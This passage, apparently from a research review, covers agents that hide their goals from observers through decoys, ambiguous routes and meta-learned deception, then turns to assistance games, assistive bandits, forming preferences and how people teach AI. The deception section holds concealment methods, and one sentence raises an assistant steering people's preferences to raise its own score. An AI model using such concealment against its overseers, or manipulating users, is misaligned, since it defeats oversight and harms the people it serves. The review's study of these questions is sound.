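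A decoy backfires if the rival expects it. If the agent always feints, its first step to the left shows that its goal is on the right, nine moves before the agent gets there. The first four moves of the ambiguous route are the same for both goals, so even a rival who knows the agent's habits can't infer the goal from those moves.

*Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* turns both ideas into optimisation problems. To create a decoy, the agent maximises its reward minus a penalty for departing from a pattern of behaviour that would fit the false goal. To create ambiguity, it maximises

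reward − β · (visits to real goals − visits to decoy goals)²

where β sets how much deception matters. The paper proves a limit on the share of reward that this costs. The limit grows in proportion to β and to the squared gap between the two kinds of visits under the best honest policy. If that policy already visits both equally often, ambiguity costs nothing.

The researchers tested these methods on a simulated network of five machines, some real and some decoys, with an adversary that tried to identify the real ones by inferring each machine's rewards from its behaviour. The system kept at least 98% of its best possible reward. That figure is probably higher than it would be in other settings, such as a robot that has to take a longer route to hide its goal. A decoy's rewards were only 1% as large as a real machine's, so the system could change what the decoys did with almost no loss of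 reward.

Putting more weight on deception didn't always make the agent better at deceiving. In one experiment, only one of five machines was real, and the agent succeeded if the adversary reached any wrong conclusion. An adversary using a neural network never picked the real machine in 100 runs when the weight β was 0.4, but picked it 42 times when β was 0.9. Random guessing would have found it about 20 times.

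### The price of secrecy

*Delay-Predictability Tradeoffs in Reaching a Secret Goal* (Tsitsiklis and Xu, 2017) works out how well an agent can hide its goal from an adversary who already knows its strategy. The agent moves through a network of places towards the goal. The adversary also knows the map and sees every move, but doesn't know the goal or the outcome of any random choices the agent makes. It gets one guess, and wins if it names the goal by the time the agent arrives. The same model could describe a small firm that wants to hide its future products from a competitor.

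Suppose every place connects directly to every other. The agent can pick k − 1 places at random, add its goal to the list, and visit them all in random order. Even an adversary who sees the list has a 1 in k chance of guessing the goal. The agent reaches its goal after about k/2 moves on average, so with k = 20 it takes about ten moves and the adversary's chance is 5%.

Tsitsiklis and Xu prove that a similar trade-off holds for any connected network. If every place is equally likely to be the goal and the agent can spend w moves on average, then under the agent's best strategy

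1 / (2w + 1) ≤ adversary's chance of a correct guess ≤ 2 / (w − d)

where d is the number of moves between the two places that are farthest apart. Take a network of 1,000 places with d = 10. An agent that spends 110 moves can hold the adversary's chance to somewhere between 0.45% and 2%. With 210 moves, the range is 0.24% to 1%.

The lower limit comes from the agent's timing. An agent that takes w moves on average can't spread its arrival evenly over a very long period, so at some moment it must arrive with probability at least 1/(2w + 1). The adversary waits for that moment and names the agent's location. For the upper limit, the agent picks a random route that passes through its goal, announces the route to the adversary, and follows it. If the agent draws the route from a suitable set, every place along it is about equally likely to be the goal.

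This is a form of ambiguity, and it works even though the adversary knows the method. Its weakness is the delay, and *Anonymous Stochastic Routing* (2019) points out that uncertainty in the agent's movement multiplies that delay. Wandering longer doesn't always help either. If one place is the goal 30% of the time, the adversary can be right at least 30% of the time by always guessing that place, however long the agent wanders.

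### When the observer learns from past trips

A real rival would usually have to learn an agent's strategy by watching it. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of trucks carrying cash through a city. After each trip, the observer finds out the full route and the true destination. A detour that fooled the observer the first time then becomes a clue, because the observer has learned where it leads.

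A fixed ambiguous route can fail in the same way. On the small map, the route was safe because its first four moves were the same for both goals. On a larger map with more goals, the routes to different goals may look ambiguous to a newcomer but differ in details that a regular observer can learn.

The observer in these experiments is a neural network. It sees the first 40% to 60% of each trip, assigns a probability to each of five possible destinations, and retrains after the trip ends. The agent then sees those probabilities. An obvious approach is to penalise the agent for the probability the observer gave to the true destination, and update the agent's policy after every trip. This always trains the agent against the previous version of the observer, because the observer updates after every trip too.

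In Cao and colleagues' method, Deceptive Meta Planning (DeMP), the agent still updates its policy after each trip. After every two trips, it also changes the starting policy for those updates so that the next round will lead to better deception. The aim resembles that of LOLA, in which the agent plans for its partner's next learning step.

The researchers ran 400 trips in a row on grids of 49 × 49 and 100 × 100 squares, and repeated the experiment 100 times. Throughout, the observer gave the true destination a lower probability with DeMP than with any other method. It got steadily better at predicting the destinations of existing deceptive planners and of the agent that only updated after each trip. DeMP's routes were slightly longer. In a further test, pirates chased the agent by heading for whichever destination the observer rated most likely. They caught agents of every kind more often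 as the observer gained experience, but the capture rate rose most slowly for DeMP.

It is less clear why DeMP works. In the paper's proof, the benefit comes from a term that accounts for how the agent's route will change the observer's next update. But the agent sees only the observer's predictions, not how it learns, and the program used a simplified calculation that leaves out second-order terms. DeMP's routes also became much more varied than those of the simpler learner, which may explain a good part of the benefit. A real rival also wouldn't report its guess after every trip, so the agent would have to infer it, for example from where the rival sends its guards.

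### When the observer sees only part of the scene

An agent may also have to consider where its observer is looking. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) studies an agent that knows which squares of a maze its observer can see, and can therefore track the observer's belief as it moves. The agent plans over pairs of the true state and the observer's current belief, and can weigh whether being seen in a certain place is worth a detour.

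In one maze, an open room has three possible goals and a single row of squares visible to the observer. An agent bound for the left goal goes to the leftmost visible square, then steps out of view and back again several times before continuing. Each appearance there raises the probability the observer assigns to the left goal. Disappearing from that square is also evidence for the left goal, because an agent with another goal might have appeared in the next visible square instead. In a different maze, where the observer notices the agent in a visible square only half the time, the agent takes a longer corridor with more visible squares.

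The agent's total penalty combines a penalty for its moves with a penalty for how far the observer's belief is from the truth at each step. For the left goal, accounting for the observer's belief took about two more moves than the shortest route but reduced the total penalty from 4.12 to 3.59. For the middle goal, it took about eight more moves and reduced the total from 3.56 to 3.10.

In these simulations, the observer reasoned exactly as the agent assumed. A person who saw a robot step in and out of a doorway several times might well conclude that it was stuck, just as people lose confidence in a robot that exaggerates too much. This kind of planning is also hard to scale. Lepers and colleagues prove that it is PSPACE-complete, which means no efficient general method is known. Their framework allows the hidden quantity to change during an episode, so it could represent an agent that switches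 goals halfway, but their tests of legibility kept the goal fixed.

### A wrong model or no model?

The main disadvantage of having no model of the observer is that the observer has to do the learning, as Bob did during his long practice with Strouse and colleagues' Alice. The people who watched the reaching videos had no such practice, but they recognised the goal sooner when the reach was legible. Even a crude model is therefore useful with strangers, provided that a cap keeps the agent from exaggerating too much. An agent without a model may also waste effort, because a penalty on all the information in its actions can push it into detours that hide its goal where nobody is looking.

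An agent can often tell when its model of a teammate is wrong. If the follower sets off for the wrong exit, the leader can see that its signal failed and try a clearer one. A rival, however, has good reason to conceal what it believes. *Quantifying Trade-Offs Between Stability and Goal-Obfuscation* (2026) uses a model of an adversary to plan movements that hide a goal while limiting how far the agent strays from its intended path. The paper leaves open how an agent could check what a real adversary believes, so an agent might follow its plan perfectly and never find out that the adversary had inferred its goal from the start.

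The harm from a wrong model also depends on how the agent uses it. On the small map, a rival who knows about the decoy has nine moves to respond, while the ambiguous route leaves any rival only one. The agent doesn't need an observer model to find the ambiguous route, since Alice learned to go up first with only a general penalty on information. So ambiguity is the safer choice against an unfamiliar rival. A decoy makes more sense when the agent has good evidence of how the rival reasons and won't meet that rival often enough for it to learn the trick.

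## How should an AI help a person who is still learning the task?

An agent can't signal a goal it doesn't know, and people often don't know their own goals. Someone new to cooking may ask a kitchen robot for soup because soup is all they have tried. If the robot takes the request as proof that they like soup best, it will keep making soup, and they may never find out that they prefer salad. The robot has to allow for what the person hasn't learned yet, and it may have to help them learn it.

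### When the person already knows best

Most research on this kind of help starts from *inverse reinforcement learning*. Instead of learning behaviour from rewards, a program watches someone's behaviour and looks for the reward that would explain it. The usual assumption is that the person knows which actions are best and sometimes slips at random. A common formula is

P(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a; θ))

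where θ stands for what the person wants and Q is the total reward they can expect after taking action a in state s. If soup is worth one point more than salad to someone, they choose soup 73% of the time. The program can then use Bayes' rule to work backwards from their choices to θ.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modeled this as a two-player game. The person and the robot both earn the person's reward, but only the person knows at the start what it is. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) explains that the person therefore has a reason to act in ways that show the robot what the reward is, because a robot that understands them is more useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that people in this game shouldn't simply act as they would alone. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement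 Learning* (2018) found that pairs in a cooking task earned more when the person chose actions that taught the robot the recipe and the robot interpreted those actions as lessons.

Researchers now call these *assistance games*. Early versions had about ten possible goals, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) handles about 10⁴⁰⁰. But it still assumes that the person knows the goal, as does *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026).

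In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), the person's preference can change every round, but the person always knows the current one. In the long run, the paper's algorithms earn at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. This guarantee holds only if nothing in the interaction affects how preferences change. A learner's preferences depend on earlier rounds, so the guarantee doesn't cover people who are still learning the task.

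### Why a learner's mistakes are different

Random mistakes matter less as a robot hears more requests. If someone who prefers salad asks for it 90% of the time, a robot that has heard 100 requests can be almost certain that the person prefers it.

A learner's mistakes depend on what they have tried, and can reinforce themselves. Suppose the first salad they tasted was bad, so they avoid salad from then on and never discover that it is usually good. The robot learns no more from their next 100 requests for soup than from that one bad salad.

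### A robot that can't taste the food

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, model this situation. A *multi-armed bandit*, named after slot machines, is a set of N options that each pay random rewards with a fixed average. The player doesn't know the averages and has to learn them by trying the options. In the kitchen, each option is a recipe, and the reward is 1 if the person enjoys the dish and 0 if not. Every round has three steps:

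1. The person proposes a recipe, based on the dishes so far and how much they enjoyed them.
2. The robot makes that recipe or a different one, based on past proposals and past dishes.
3. The person tastes the dish and learns the reward, which the robot never sees.

The pair's regret is

Σ (μ* − μₐ), summed over the rounds

where μ* is the average reward of the best recipe and μₐ is that of the recipe the robot made. If the best recipe pleases the person 80% of the time and the robot makes one that pleases them 50% of the time, the round adds 0.3.

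The robot can always do as well as the person would alone by following their proposals. But the pair can't do better than an ideal player who sees every reward directly, since the robot learns about rewards only through the person.

### When copying works and when it fails

If the person already knows the best recipe and only slips at random, the robot can make whatever they have proposed most often. Chan and colleagues prove that its expected regret then stays below a fixed limit, however long the game lasts:

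regret ≤ Σ (μ* − μᵢ) / (√f* − √fᵢ)², summed over the worse recipes

Here f* is how often the person proposes the best recipe, and fᵢ is how often they propose recipe i. With two recipes and a person who proposes the better one 90% of the time, the robot makes at most 2.5 wrong dishes on average, because the chance that the wrong recipe has the most proposals shrinks exponentially as proposals accumulate. In an ordinary bandit, where the player must learn the rewards, no strategy can keep its regret below a fixed limit for every possible set of rewards.

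More generally, copying works in the long run whenever the person proposes the best recipe more often than any other. Eventually that recipe takes a permanent lead in the count, and the robot makes it every time.

A learner may never reach that point. Suppose a person knows that an old recipe pleases them half the time, and they haven't tried a new one that would please them 80% of the time. They propose the new recipe first, and after that they always propose whichever has the better average so far. One time in five, the first dish disappoints them. The new recipe's average is then zero, so they go back to the old one.

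Each recipe now has one proposal. If the robot breaks ties in favour of the latest proposal, it makes the old recipe. The person learns nothing about the new one, so they propose the old one again, and its lead grows every round. The pair lose 0.3 per round forever. Chan and colleagues prove in general that a copying robot and a learner who never experiments can keep each other stuck on a poor option.

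A person who never experiments could get stuck on the old recipe even without the robot. But the copying robot can also trap someone who does experiment. Suppose they still ask for the new recipe one time in twenty. Alone, they would eventually find out how good it is. The robot treats those requests as mistakes and makes the old recipe, which keeps them from finding out.

The robot can solve this problem by doing the experimenting itself. It can make each recipe on a schedule that becomes sparser but never ends, and otherwise make the person's most frequent proposal. For example, it could experiment only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. That takes up 1% of the first 10,000 rounds and 0.1% of the first million, but the person keeps tasting every recipe, so their averages approach the true values. As long as they usually propose the recipe with the best average, their most frequent proposal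 eventually becomes the best recipe. Chan and colleagues prove that the average regret per round then falls to zero, though their proof doesn't establish how quickly.

### A poor strategy that reveals every reward

Better learners are not necessarily easier to help. Chan and colleagues show this with a simple rule called *win-stay-lose-shift*. A person who follows it proposes the last dish again if they enjoyed it, and otherwise picks a different one at random.

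Without help, this person never stops switching between recipes. Suppose one recipe pleases them 80% of the time and another 40%. They switch away from the better recipe after 20% of its dishes and from the worse one after 60%, so they spend 75% of their time on the better recipe. On average, they are pleased in 70% of rounds, compared with 80% if they always chose the better recipe.

With a robot, the same habit is ideal. The person proposes the dish the robot just made if they liked it, and a different one if they didn't. The robot can therefore work out every reward by comparing its last dish with the next proposal, which lets it run the best available bandit algorithm. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair can match the lowest regret achievable with direct access to the rewards.

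A careful learner who has already tasted 100 dishes reveals much less, because one more dish rarely changes what they propose. The proposals don't need to be sensible, as long as the robot knows what they mean. For example, the person could name recipe 1 after every good dish and recipe 0 after every bad one. All this relies on rewards having only two values. If enjoyment came in ten grades, the robot couldn't work out the grade from whether the person stayed with a recipe or switched.

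### How much the person has to reveal

Chan and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to any learning rule. Let f be the largest acceptable chance that the robot makes the wrong recipe in a given round. By then, the mutual information between the best recipe and the person's proposals (how far the proposals reduce uncertainty about which recipe is best) must be at least

(1 − f) · log₂ N − 1 bits

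With 16 equally likely recipes, there are 4 bits to learn, and a robot that is wrong at most 10% of the time needs at least 2.6 bits. The proof uses Fano's inequality, which gives a minimum for how much information someone must have received to usually guess a hidden value correctly. This minimum is loose when there are few options, and with two recipes it requires no information.

The robot also has to let the person explore, because people can't pass on more about the rewards than they have observed. A robot that always makes its current best guess may leave them with nothing new to tell it.

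### Explore, observe, exploit

The researchers then trained robots to help simulated people in games of 50 rounds with four options. Each robot was a neural network that received the proposals and its own past choices. Rewards guided its training, but the network never received them as input.

The simulated people followed one of five learning rules. *Epsilon-greedy* learners propose the option with the best average 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. *Thompson sampling* proposes each option with the probability that it is the best, given the evidence. *Upper credible limit*, which researchers have used to model human choices, favours options the person knows less about and adds some randomness. The *Gittins index* is the optimal strategy for a long game in which later rewards count for less. The fifth rule was *win-stay-lose-shift*.

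The robots significantly improved the performance of learners using every rule except the Gittins index, which was already close to optimal. With a robot's help, win-stay-lose-shift learners had a regret of 3.5, compared with 3.2 for Gittins learners on their own. Across 12 variants of the rules, learners had lower regret with a robot's help when their first five proposals revealed more about the best option (a correlation of −0.82). Less random learners were generally easier to help.

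In another version of the game, the robot moves first and either chooses an option or lets the person choose. The trained robot began by trying all the options about equally so that the person could form good estimates. It then let the person choose and observed which option they preferred. For the remaining rounds, it chose that option itself.

The order makes sense because a beginner's choices contain little information until the beginner has something to compare. A robot trained with people who already knew the best option skipped the exploration.

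### When the robot assumes the wrong rule

In these tests, each robot helped a person who followed the same learning rule as in the robot's training. Chan and colleagues also paired each robot with people who followed other rules. The table gives the change in total reward over 50 rounds, compared with the person playing alone.

| Person's actual rule | Robot assumes the correct rule | Robot assumes epsilon-greedy | Robot assumes Gittins index | Robot assumes the person already knows best |
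|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Epsilon-greedy** | +2.13 | +2.13 | −0.11 | −3.95 |
| **Win-stay-lose-shift** | +3.75 | +0.94 | −2.21 | −1.97 |
| **Thompson sampling** | +0.60 | +0.33 | −1.53 | −0.19 |
| **Upper credible limit** | +2.43 | +1.76 | +0.74 | +1.28 |
| **Gittins index** | −0.71 | −1.09 | −0.71 | −1.50 |

When the robot assumed the person already knew the best option, four of the five kinds of learner did worse than with no help. Assuming a near-perfect learner was also harmful in most cases. The epsilon-greedy assumption was the safest, since it helped all four of the weaker learners. This may be because it allows for frequent mistakes, though the experiment doesn't test that explanation. The loss with Gittins learners probably comes from imperfect training, because a robot that copied them would have lost nothing.

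Wrongly assuming that a learner is an expert also distorts the robot's estimate of the rewards. After watching a learner make five choices, a program that assumed the person was an expert often had a worse estimate than it started with. This happened with three of the five learning rules.

### Learning how people learn

Real people may not follow any of these rules, which Chan and colleagues list as a major limitation. Another is that a bandit has no sequence of states, so making one dish doesn't affect what the robot can make next. In a real kitchen, burning the onions changes what the cook can do next.

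Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, address both limitations. They study tasks with states, such as steering a robot arm, and learn the person's learning rule from data. The person's current understanding is a set of numbers, θ_H, which might be their estimate of how sluggishly the arm responds. It changes by an unknown rule:

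θ_H at the next step = f(θ_H at the start, everything the person has seen and done)

A transformer learns f from recordings of people getting used to the arm. Nobody can observe a person's current beliefs, θ_H, directly, so training fits f to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, assuming that people act nearly optimally given those beliefs. The robot then includes θ_H in its planning and can choose actions based on what the person will learn from them.

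In simulations, this robot corrected people's misunderstandings faster than practice alone, and usually stopped intervening once they understood. A robot that assumed people don't learn gave too little help early on and eventually carried out their mistaken commands. The teaching robot also did better in a small study with a real robot arm. In all these tests, however, the robot already knew the right answer, such as how the arm really moved, whereas the robot in the assistive bandit has to learn the answer from the person it is helping.

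### Correcting a bias

A robot that can model how someone chooses must still decide which of their habits to correct. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) simulates people who feel losses more strongly than gains and overestimate small probabilities. The robot observes which kind of outcome each choice produces but not how much the person values it. It looks for the values that best explain the person's choices, removes the bias and picks the option with the highest average value.

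When the riskier of two options was better, the biased person earned 82.0 points alone and 84.1 with the robot, a gain that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.058). An unbiased learner earned 100.4. When the safer option was better, caution was an advantage, and the robot's help lowered the person's score from 161.4 to 159.2, a statistically significant loss.

The benefit is therefore doubtful, even though Koller and colleagues told the robot exactly how strong each bias was. It's also unclear whether the robot should correct this kind of caution. Some people dislike uncertainty for its own sake, and a higher average result may not be better for them.

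### What a learner's choices reveal

Watching a learner can be more informative than watching an expert. An expert who always makes the best recipe shows only that the other recipes are worse. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) shows that a learner's choices can also reveal how much worse they are.

One type of learner keeps trying every option and drops one when its average falls too far below the best option's. The required gap shrinks as the number of tries grows. In a game of 10,000 rounds, a learner who drops an option after 1,000 tries must have seen a gap of about 0.27, compared with about 0.14 for one who drops it after 4,000. An observer who knows this rule can work out the gap from when the learner drops the option.

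Guo and colleagues study an observer who estimates how good each option is by watching a learner choose. They prove that the error in the estimate for an option can't shrink faster than 1/√n, where n is the expected number of times the learner tries that option. A learner who spends more rounds on poor options is therefore easier to learn from. But a learner who tries options at random for a fixed period and then commits to the best one reveals only which option that was.

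*Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) studies a system that recommends items and observes only whether the person accepts them. The person rejects an item only when another is clearly better, so beginners accept almost everything. The system first recommends items until the person has enough experience, then drops each item the first time they reject it. These two stages resemble the explore and observe phases of Chan and colleagues' robot.

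Getting this experience takes time. With five kinds of item, the simplest version of the algorithm waits for 200 acceptances to have a 95% chance of ending with the best item, and 1,000 for a 99% chance. Yao and colleagues prove that the number of recommendations must grow in proportion to one over the acceptable chance of error. If the system could observe the rewards, the number would only need to grow logarithmically. *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (2022) extends the approach to people who judge an item better once they have tried similar ones.

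### Preferences that are still forming

An assistant that can talk could ask people what they want, but this fails if they don't know yet. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) found that asking before acting made an agent much more successful in its first interaction. When preferences drifted, agents that only asked beforehand adapted poorly because they needed feedback after each action.

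Feedback can also be hard to interpret. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) suggests that people who score an AI during training at first reward it for trying and later expect results. In the paper's longer tasks, similar behaviour didn't consistently get similar scores. Changing standards could explain this, but so could ordinary inconsistency.

*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trains language models to help people discover what they want. Its simulated user has a tree of wishes that run from vague to specific. A user who wants a poem about an animal might discover that they want it to be about a pet, and then about a cat. They can't ask for a cat until the assistant mentions one or offers a poem that includes one. The model earns one point for each newly discovered wish and loses up to one point for a long reply.

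In creative writing, this training raised the discovery score of a small model, Qwen3-8B, to 45.2, compared with 39.0 when the model was only prompted to explore. An earlier method that mainly trained a model to ask clarifying questions did slightly worse than no training, because the simulated users often couldn't answer. The newer method assumes that people never change their minds about a wish once they discover it. In 75 conversations with real people, the researchers found only four clear reversals, though the writing tasks were short.

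*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) distinguishes preferences by what a person needs to form them. A shopper can usually state a price limit when asked, but may need examples to choose a style and an explanation to choose a fabric. The paper's simulated shoppers start with few preferences, talk to an assistant for up to five turns, and then choose from its five recommendations using only what they have learned.

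Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it received the full list of preferences at the start. When it worked with a simulated shopper, the pair chose correctly only 27.6% of the time. The best result among the five models was 56%, by GPT-5.2 on clothing. The models asked many questions but didn't offer technical explanations unprompted. Replacing one model's descriptions of example items with complete ones raised its average success rate from 36% to 46%. As in the bandit, showing people more options before relying on their choices seems to help.

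*AcCoRD* (2026) tests models on preferences that form only when the user sees something relevant, such as a shopper who learns that a type of shoe exists and then wants it. In its shopping tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.80 out of 1 on preferences that users had but hadn't mentioned, and 0.23 on those that formed during the conversation. The difference was smaller in travel planning, where it scored 0.88 and 0.65. Prompting models to consider their uncertainty about the user didn't reliably help. All the models tested are older than the best ones of late 2026, so current scores may be higher.

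In these simulations, as in the bandit, the person has a right answer to discover. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people instead build their preferences through interaction, and that even measuring a preference can change it. If so, there may be no fixed best recipe to measure regret against. A robot could also raise its score by teaching people to like whatever is easiest to make, which is the same problem as an agent steering its partner for its own benefit.

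*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains an agent to increase how much the person's own actions affect the world, without estimating the person's preferences. Such an agent doesn't need to know how the person learns or what they will eventually want. But it has no direct incentive to help them find out what they like, so a beginner cook could have every ingredient within reach and never try a salad they would enjoy.

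## What do studies of people teaching AI systems show?

Most of the learners in the previous section were simulated people who followed a single fixed rule. Real teachers change their methods as they go, often in response to the AI, so an AI that treats their signals as always meaning the same thing will misread some of them.

### Feedback that depends on the learner

A teacher's feedback may depend on how well the learner usually does, though many programs that learn from praise and criticism assume it depends only on the action. Suppose a robot cook knows three ways to make a salad, worth 0, 6 and 10 points to its teacher. The teacher might well praise the 6-point method if the robot has only ever made the 0-point salad, but might scold the robot for it if it usually makes the 10-point salad.

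In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption by having online recruits train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares, an "alright" dog avoided them but took a long way round, and a "good" dog took the shortest safe path. After every step, the person set a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise).

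The researchers had programmed the dog's moves in advance. Each person saw one kind of behaviour in the first two rounds, and everyone saw "alright" behaviour in the third. The table shows the feedback on the first step of the third round, when every dog made the same move.

| Dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Average feedback | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| **Bad** (so the dog improved) | 9.8 | 22.2 |
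| **Alright** (no change) | −18.3 | 24.6 |
| **Good** (so the dog got worse) | −10.8 | 20.7 |

On average, people praised the move if their dog had improved and criticised it otherwise. The gap between the first two groups is 28 points, or about 1.2 standard deviations, a large effect. The first group differed significantly from each of the others (p < 0.01), though the description of the experiment doesn't include the number of participants.

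MacGlashan and colleagues propose that human feedback resembles an action's advantage over the learner's average behaviour. The 6-point method has an advantage of 6 for a robot that nearly always makes the 0-point salad, but −4 for one that nearly always makes the 10-point salad. Once the robot reliably makes the best salad, doing so again has zero advantage, so praise should fade.

Their program, COACH, uses the person's feedback f in place of a calculated advantage:

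change in policy = α · f · ∇log π(a | s)

where α sets the size of each change. If the feedback really equals the advantage, the policy converges to one that no small change can improve. Silence counts as zero and leaves the policy alone. An earlier method, TAMER, learns to predict a fixed amount of feedback for each action. When a satisfied teacher stops praising a good action, TAMER may lower its estimate of that action and unlearn it.

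COACH also has to allow for people's reaction time, which is about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are commenting on. The researchers used COACH to teach five behaviours to a wheeled robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so feedback would arrive 6 to 24 decisions late. The program therefore applies the feedback to earlier actions.

The dog experiment supports the general idea better than the exact formula. In the group that saw no change, the dog's move had an advantage of zero, yet the average feedback was −18.3, no milder than the feedback from people whose dog had got worse. People in the no-change group had already watched the dog do the same thing twice whatever feedback they gave, which may have made them harsher.

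### What a teacher's silence means

Some teachers use silence as a signal, although COACH treats it as neutral. In *Learning Something from Nothing* (2014), Loftin, Peng and colleagues had people train a virtual dog to chase away rats. After each move, people could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. In 55% of sessions across two studies with 105 people, the trainers usually rewarded correct moves but left wrong ones unpunished. In another 41%, they usually responded to both.

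If a teacher rewards 90% of correct moves and punishes 10% of wrong ones, silence is nine times as likely after a wrong move as after a correct one. If the teacher instead rewards 10% of correct moves and punishes 90% of wrong ones, silence is nine times as likely after a correct move. A program that estimates these rates for its own teacher can learn from silence, but one that assumes the wrong rates will learn the opposite of what the teacher meant.

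People can also change how often they reward and punish during training, though in the first study they kept to one approach in 84.7% of sessions. Of the 64 sessions that began with many rewards and few punishments, 10 ended with many of both, and this change often coincided with better performance by the dog.

A third study, with 211 people recruited online, replaced the dog with a robot, a snake or an arrow in some sessions. The picture made little difference. In 83% to 88% of sessions with each of the four, people usually responded to both correct and wrong moves, about twice the share in the earlier studies. The change of participants may explain the increase, since the earlier studies recruited partly from dog-training groups, where rewarding without punishing is common. The third study also paid a bonus if the agent learned well, which may have encouraged people to give as much feedback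 as possible.

### Teachers who revise their methods

People also adjust their teaching as they develop an idea of how the learner works. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. They could send Sophie a reward between −1 and 1 at any time, and could click on an object to show that the reward was about it. The program recorded these clicks but learned from every reward in the same way. All but one participant succeeded in teaching the task.

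The instructions described rewards as feedback, but many people used them to suggest what to do next. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the bowl or tray while it was empty on the shelf. This reward makes sense only as a hint to pick the object up, but Sophie's program processed it as a reward for the current state of the kitchen.

Many people later stopped clicking on objects, and several said in interviews that clicking didn't seem to work. People also sent more rewards as training went on. The average over the whole session was 0.77 rewards per action, but by the third quarter many people were sending about one per action. Some said they had realized their feedback was helping, even though Sophie showed no immediate reaction.

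This is the reverse of the fading praise that COACH was designed for and that MacGlashan and colleagues found in several earlier studies. Sophie's improvement came late and in jumps, so people may have needed time to see that teaching was worth the effort. The delay is a disadvantage for an ordinary reinforcement learner, which benefits more from early rewards than from late ones.

On average, 69.8% of rewards were positive. Most people already favoured positive rewards in the first quarter of training, before Sophie had learned much. Some participants believed that encouragement would help her learn. Others may have given up on criticism because it had no visible effect.

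The study had no comparison group, and a software error left only 13 people in some analyses. The changes in behaviour are clear from the recorded sessions, but the explanation that people had revised their understanding of the learner is based mainly on the interviews.

### What people infer from watching an AI learn

*Can You See How I Learn?* (Hilpert, Hou and colleagues, 2025) examined how accurately people judge a robot's learning progress. In the study, 34 people watched videos of two simulated robots learning by trial and error, one to clean a room without breaking vases and the other to push a box of medicine to a target. After clips from early, middle and late in training, participants estimated how much of the task each robot had learned. Their estimates rose over time and correctly reflected that the cleaning robot learned faster at first and the other caught up later.

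People were less accurate about how the robots learned. They described the robots much as they might describe a person, with goals, knowledge and deliberate decisions. Only eight of their 1,105 statements explicitly referred to machine-learning mechanisms, even though everyone had read a short introduction to reinforcement learning. In an earlier, smaller interview study, one of the nine participants thought a program was trying to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although safety was not part of its reward.

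The questionnaire had direct questions about the robots' goals, knowledge and decisions, which probably encouraged some of this language. The study involved no teaching, so it doesn't show whether such misunderstandings lead to worse instruction.

*Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) provides some evidence that they do. In the study, 305 participants each trained three virtual dogs to walk home from any of four tiles in a row. The dog started on the tile next to the door, so a dog that went straight home would never practise from the other tiles. The quickest method is to reward the dog for walking away from home, then teach it to turn round.

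Some of the dogs weighed only the immediate reward, while others also weighed future rewards, with a discount factor γ of up to 0.9. Chuang and colleagues proved that an ideal teacher could train every kind equally fast, in about 11 steps. But people taught less efficiently the more weight the dog gave to future rewards.

A short-sighted dog treats praise as feedback on its last move, which is probably how most people mean it. A far-sighted dog tries to accumulate praise. If it earns 1 point for a step towards the door and loses 0.5 for a step back, it can keep gaining points by pacing to and fro. A more sophisticated learner can therefore be harder to teach if it doesn't learn the way the teacher expects.

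### Showing a goal instead of just pursuing it

Teachers can also demonstrate a task, and they do it differently when they know that someone is learning from them. Suppose a cook who wants lettuce can take either of two equally short routes and uses each half the time, while a cook who wants onions takes the left route nine times in ten. If an onlooker thinks the two goals equally likely, seeing the cook go right makes lettuce 83% likely, while seeing the cook go left makes it only 36% likely. A cook who wants lettuce and is just making salad has no reason to prefer either route, but one who is also teaching the onlooker should always go right.

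Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus doing*, built a Bayesian model of how showing a task differs from just doing it. In two experiments, people who were teaching changed their behaviour in the ways the model predicted. Chuang and colleagues summarise the finding as people showing a task taking extra actions that convey information, while people only doing it take just the actions they need. Ho and colleagues also found that even standard inverse reinforcement learning did better with demonstrations meant to teach.

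The extra actions could mislead an AI that takes every move as a necessary part of the task. If a teacher lifts a lettuce high in the air before chopping it, the AI might wrongly conclude that lifting is part of making a salad. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2021) argue that a demonstration depends on both sides understanding that the actor means to convey something. That shared understanding gives a pause, a repetition or an exaggeration its meaning.

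### An assistant that learns from ordinary moves

An AI might gain this kind of understanding by practising with a partner who knows the goal. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) trained two programs together on a small grid containing ten objects of two kinds. One program, the *principal*, was told which kind to collect, and the other, the assistant, had to infer it. Each correct object added 1 point to the pair's shared score, and each wrong one subtracted 1. A game lasted ten steps, and neither program was shown the rewards until it ended.

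The researchers trained ten pairs and tested them on new games. In one version the principal could move freely, and in the other each of its moves cost the pair 0.4 points. These are the average joint scores:

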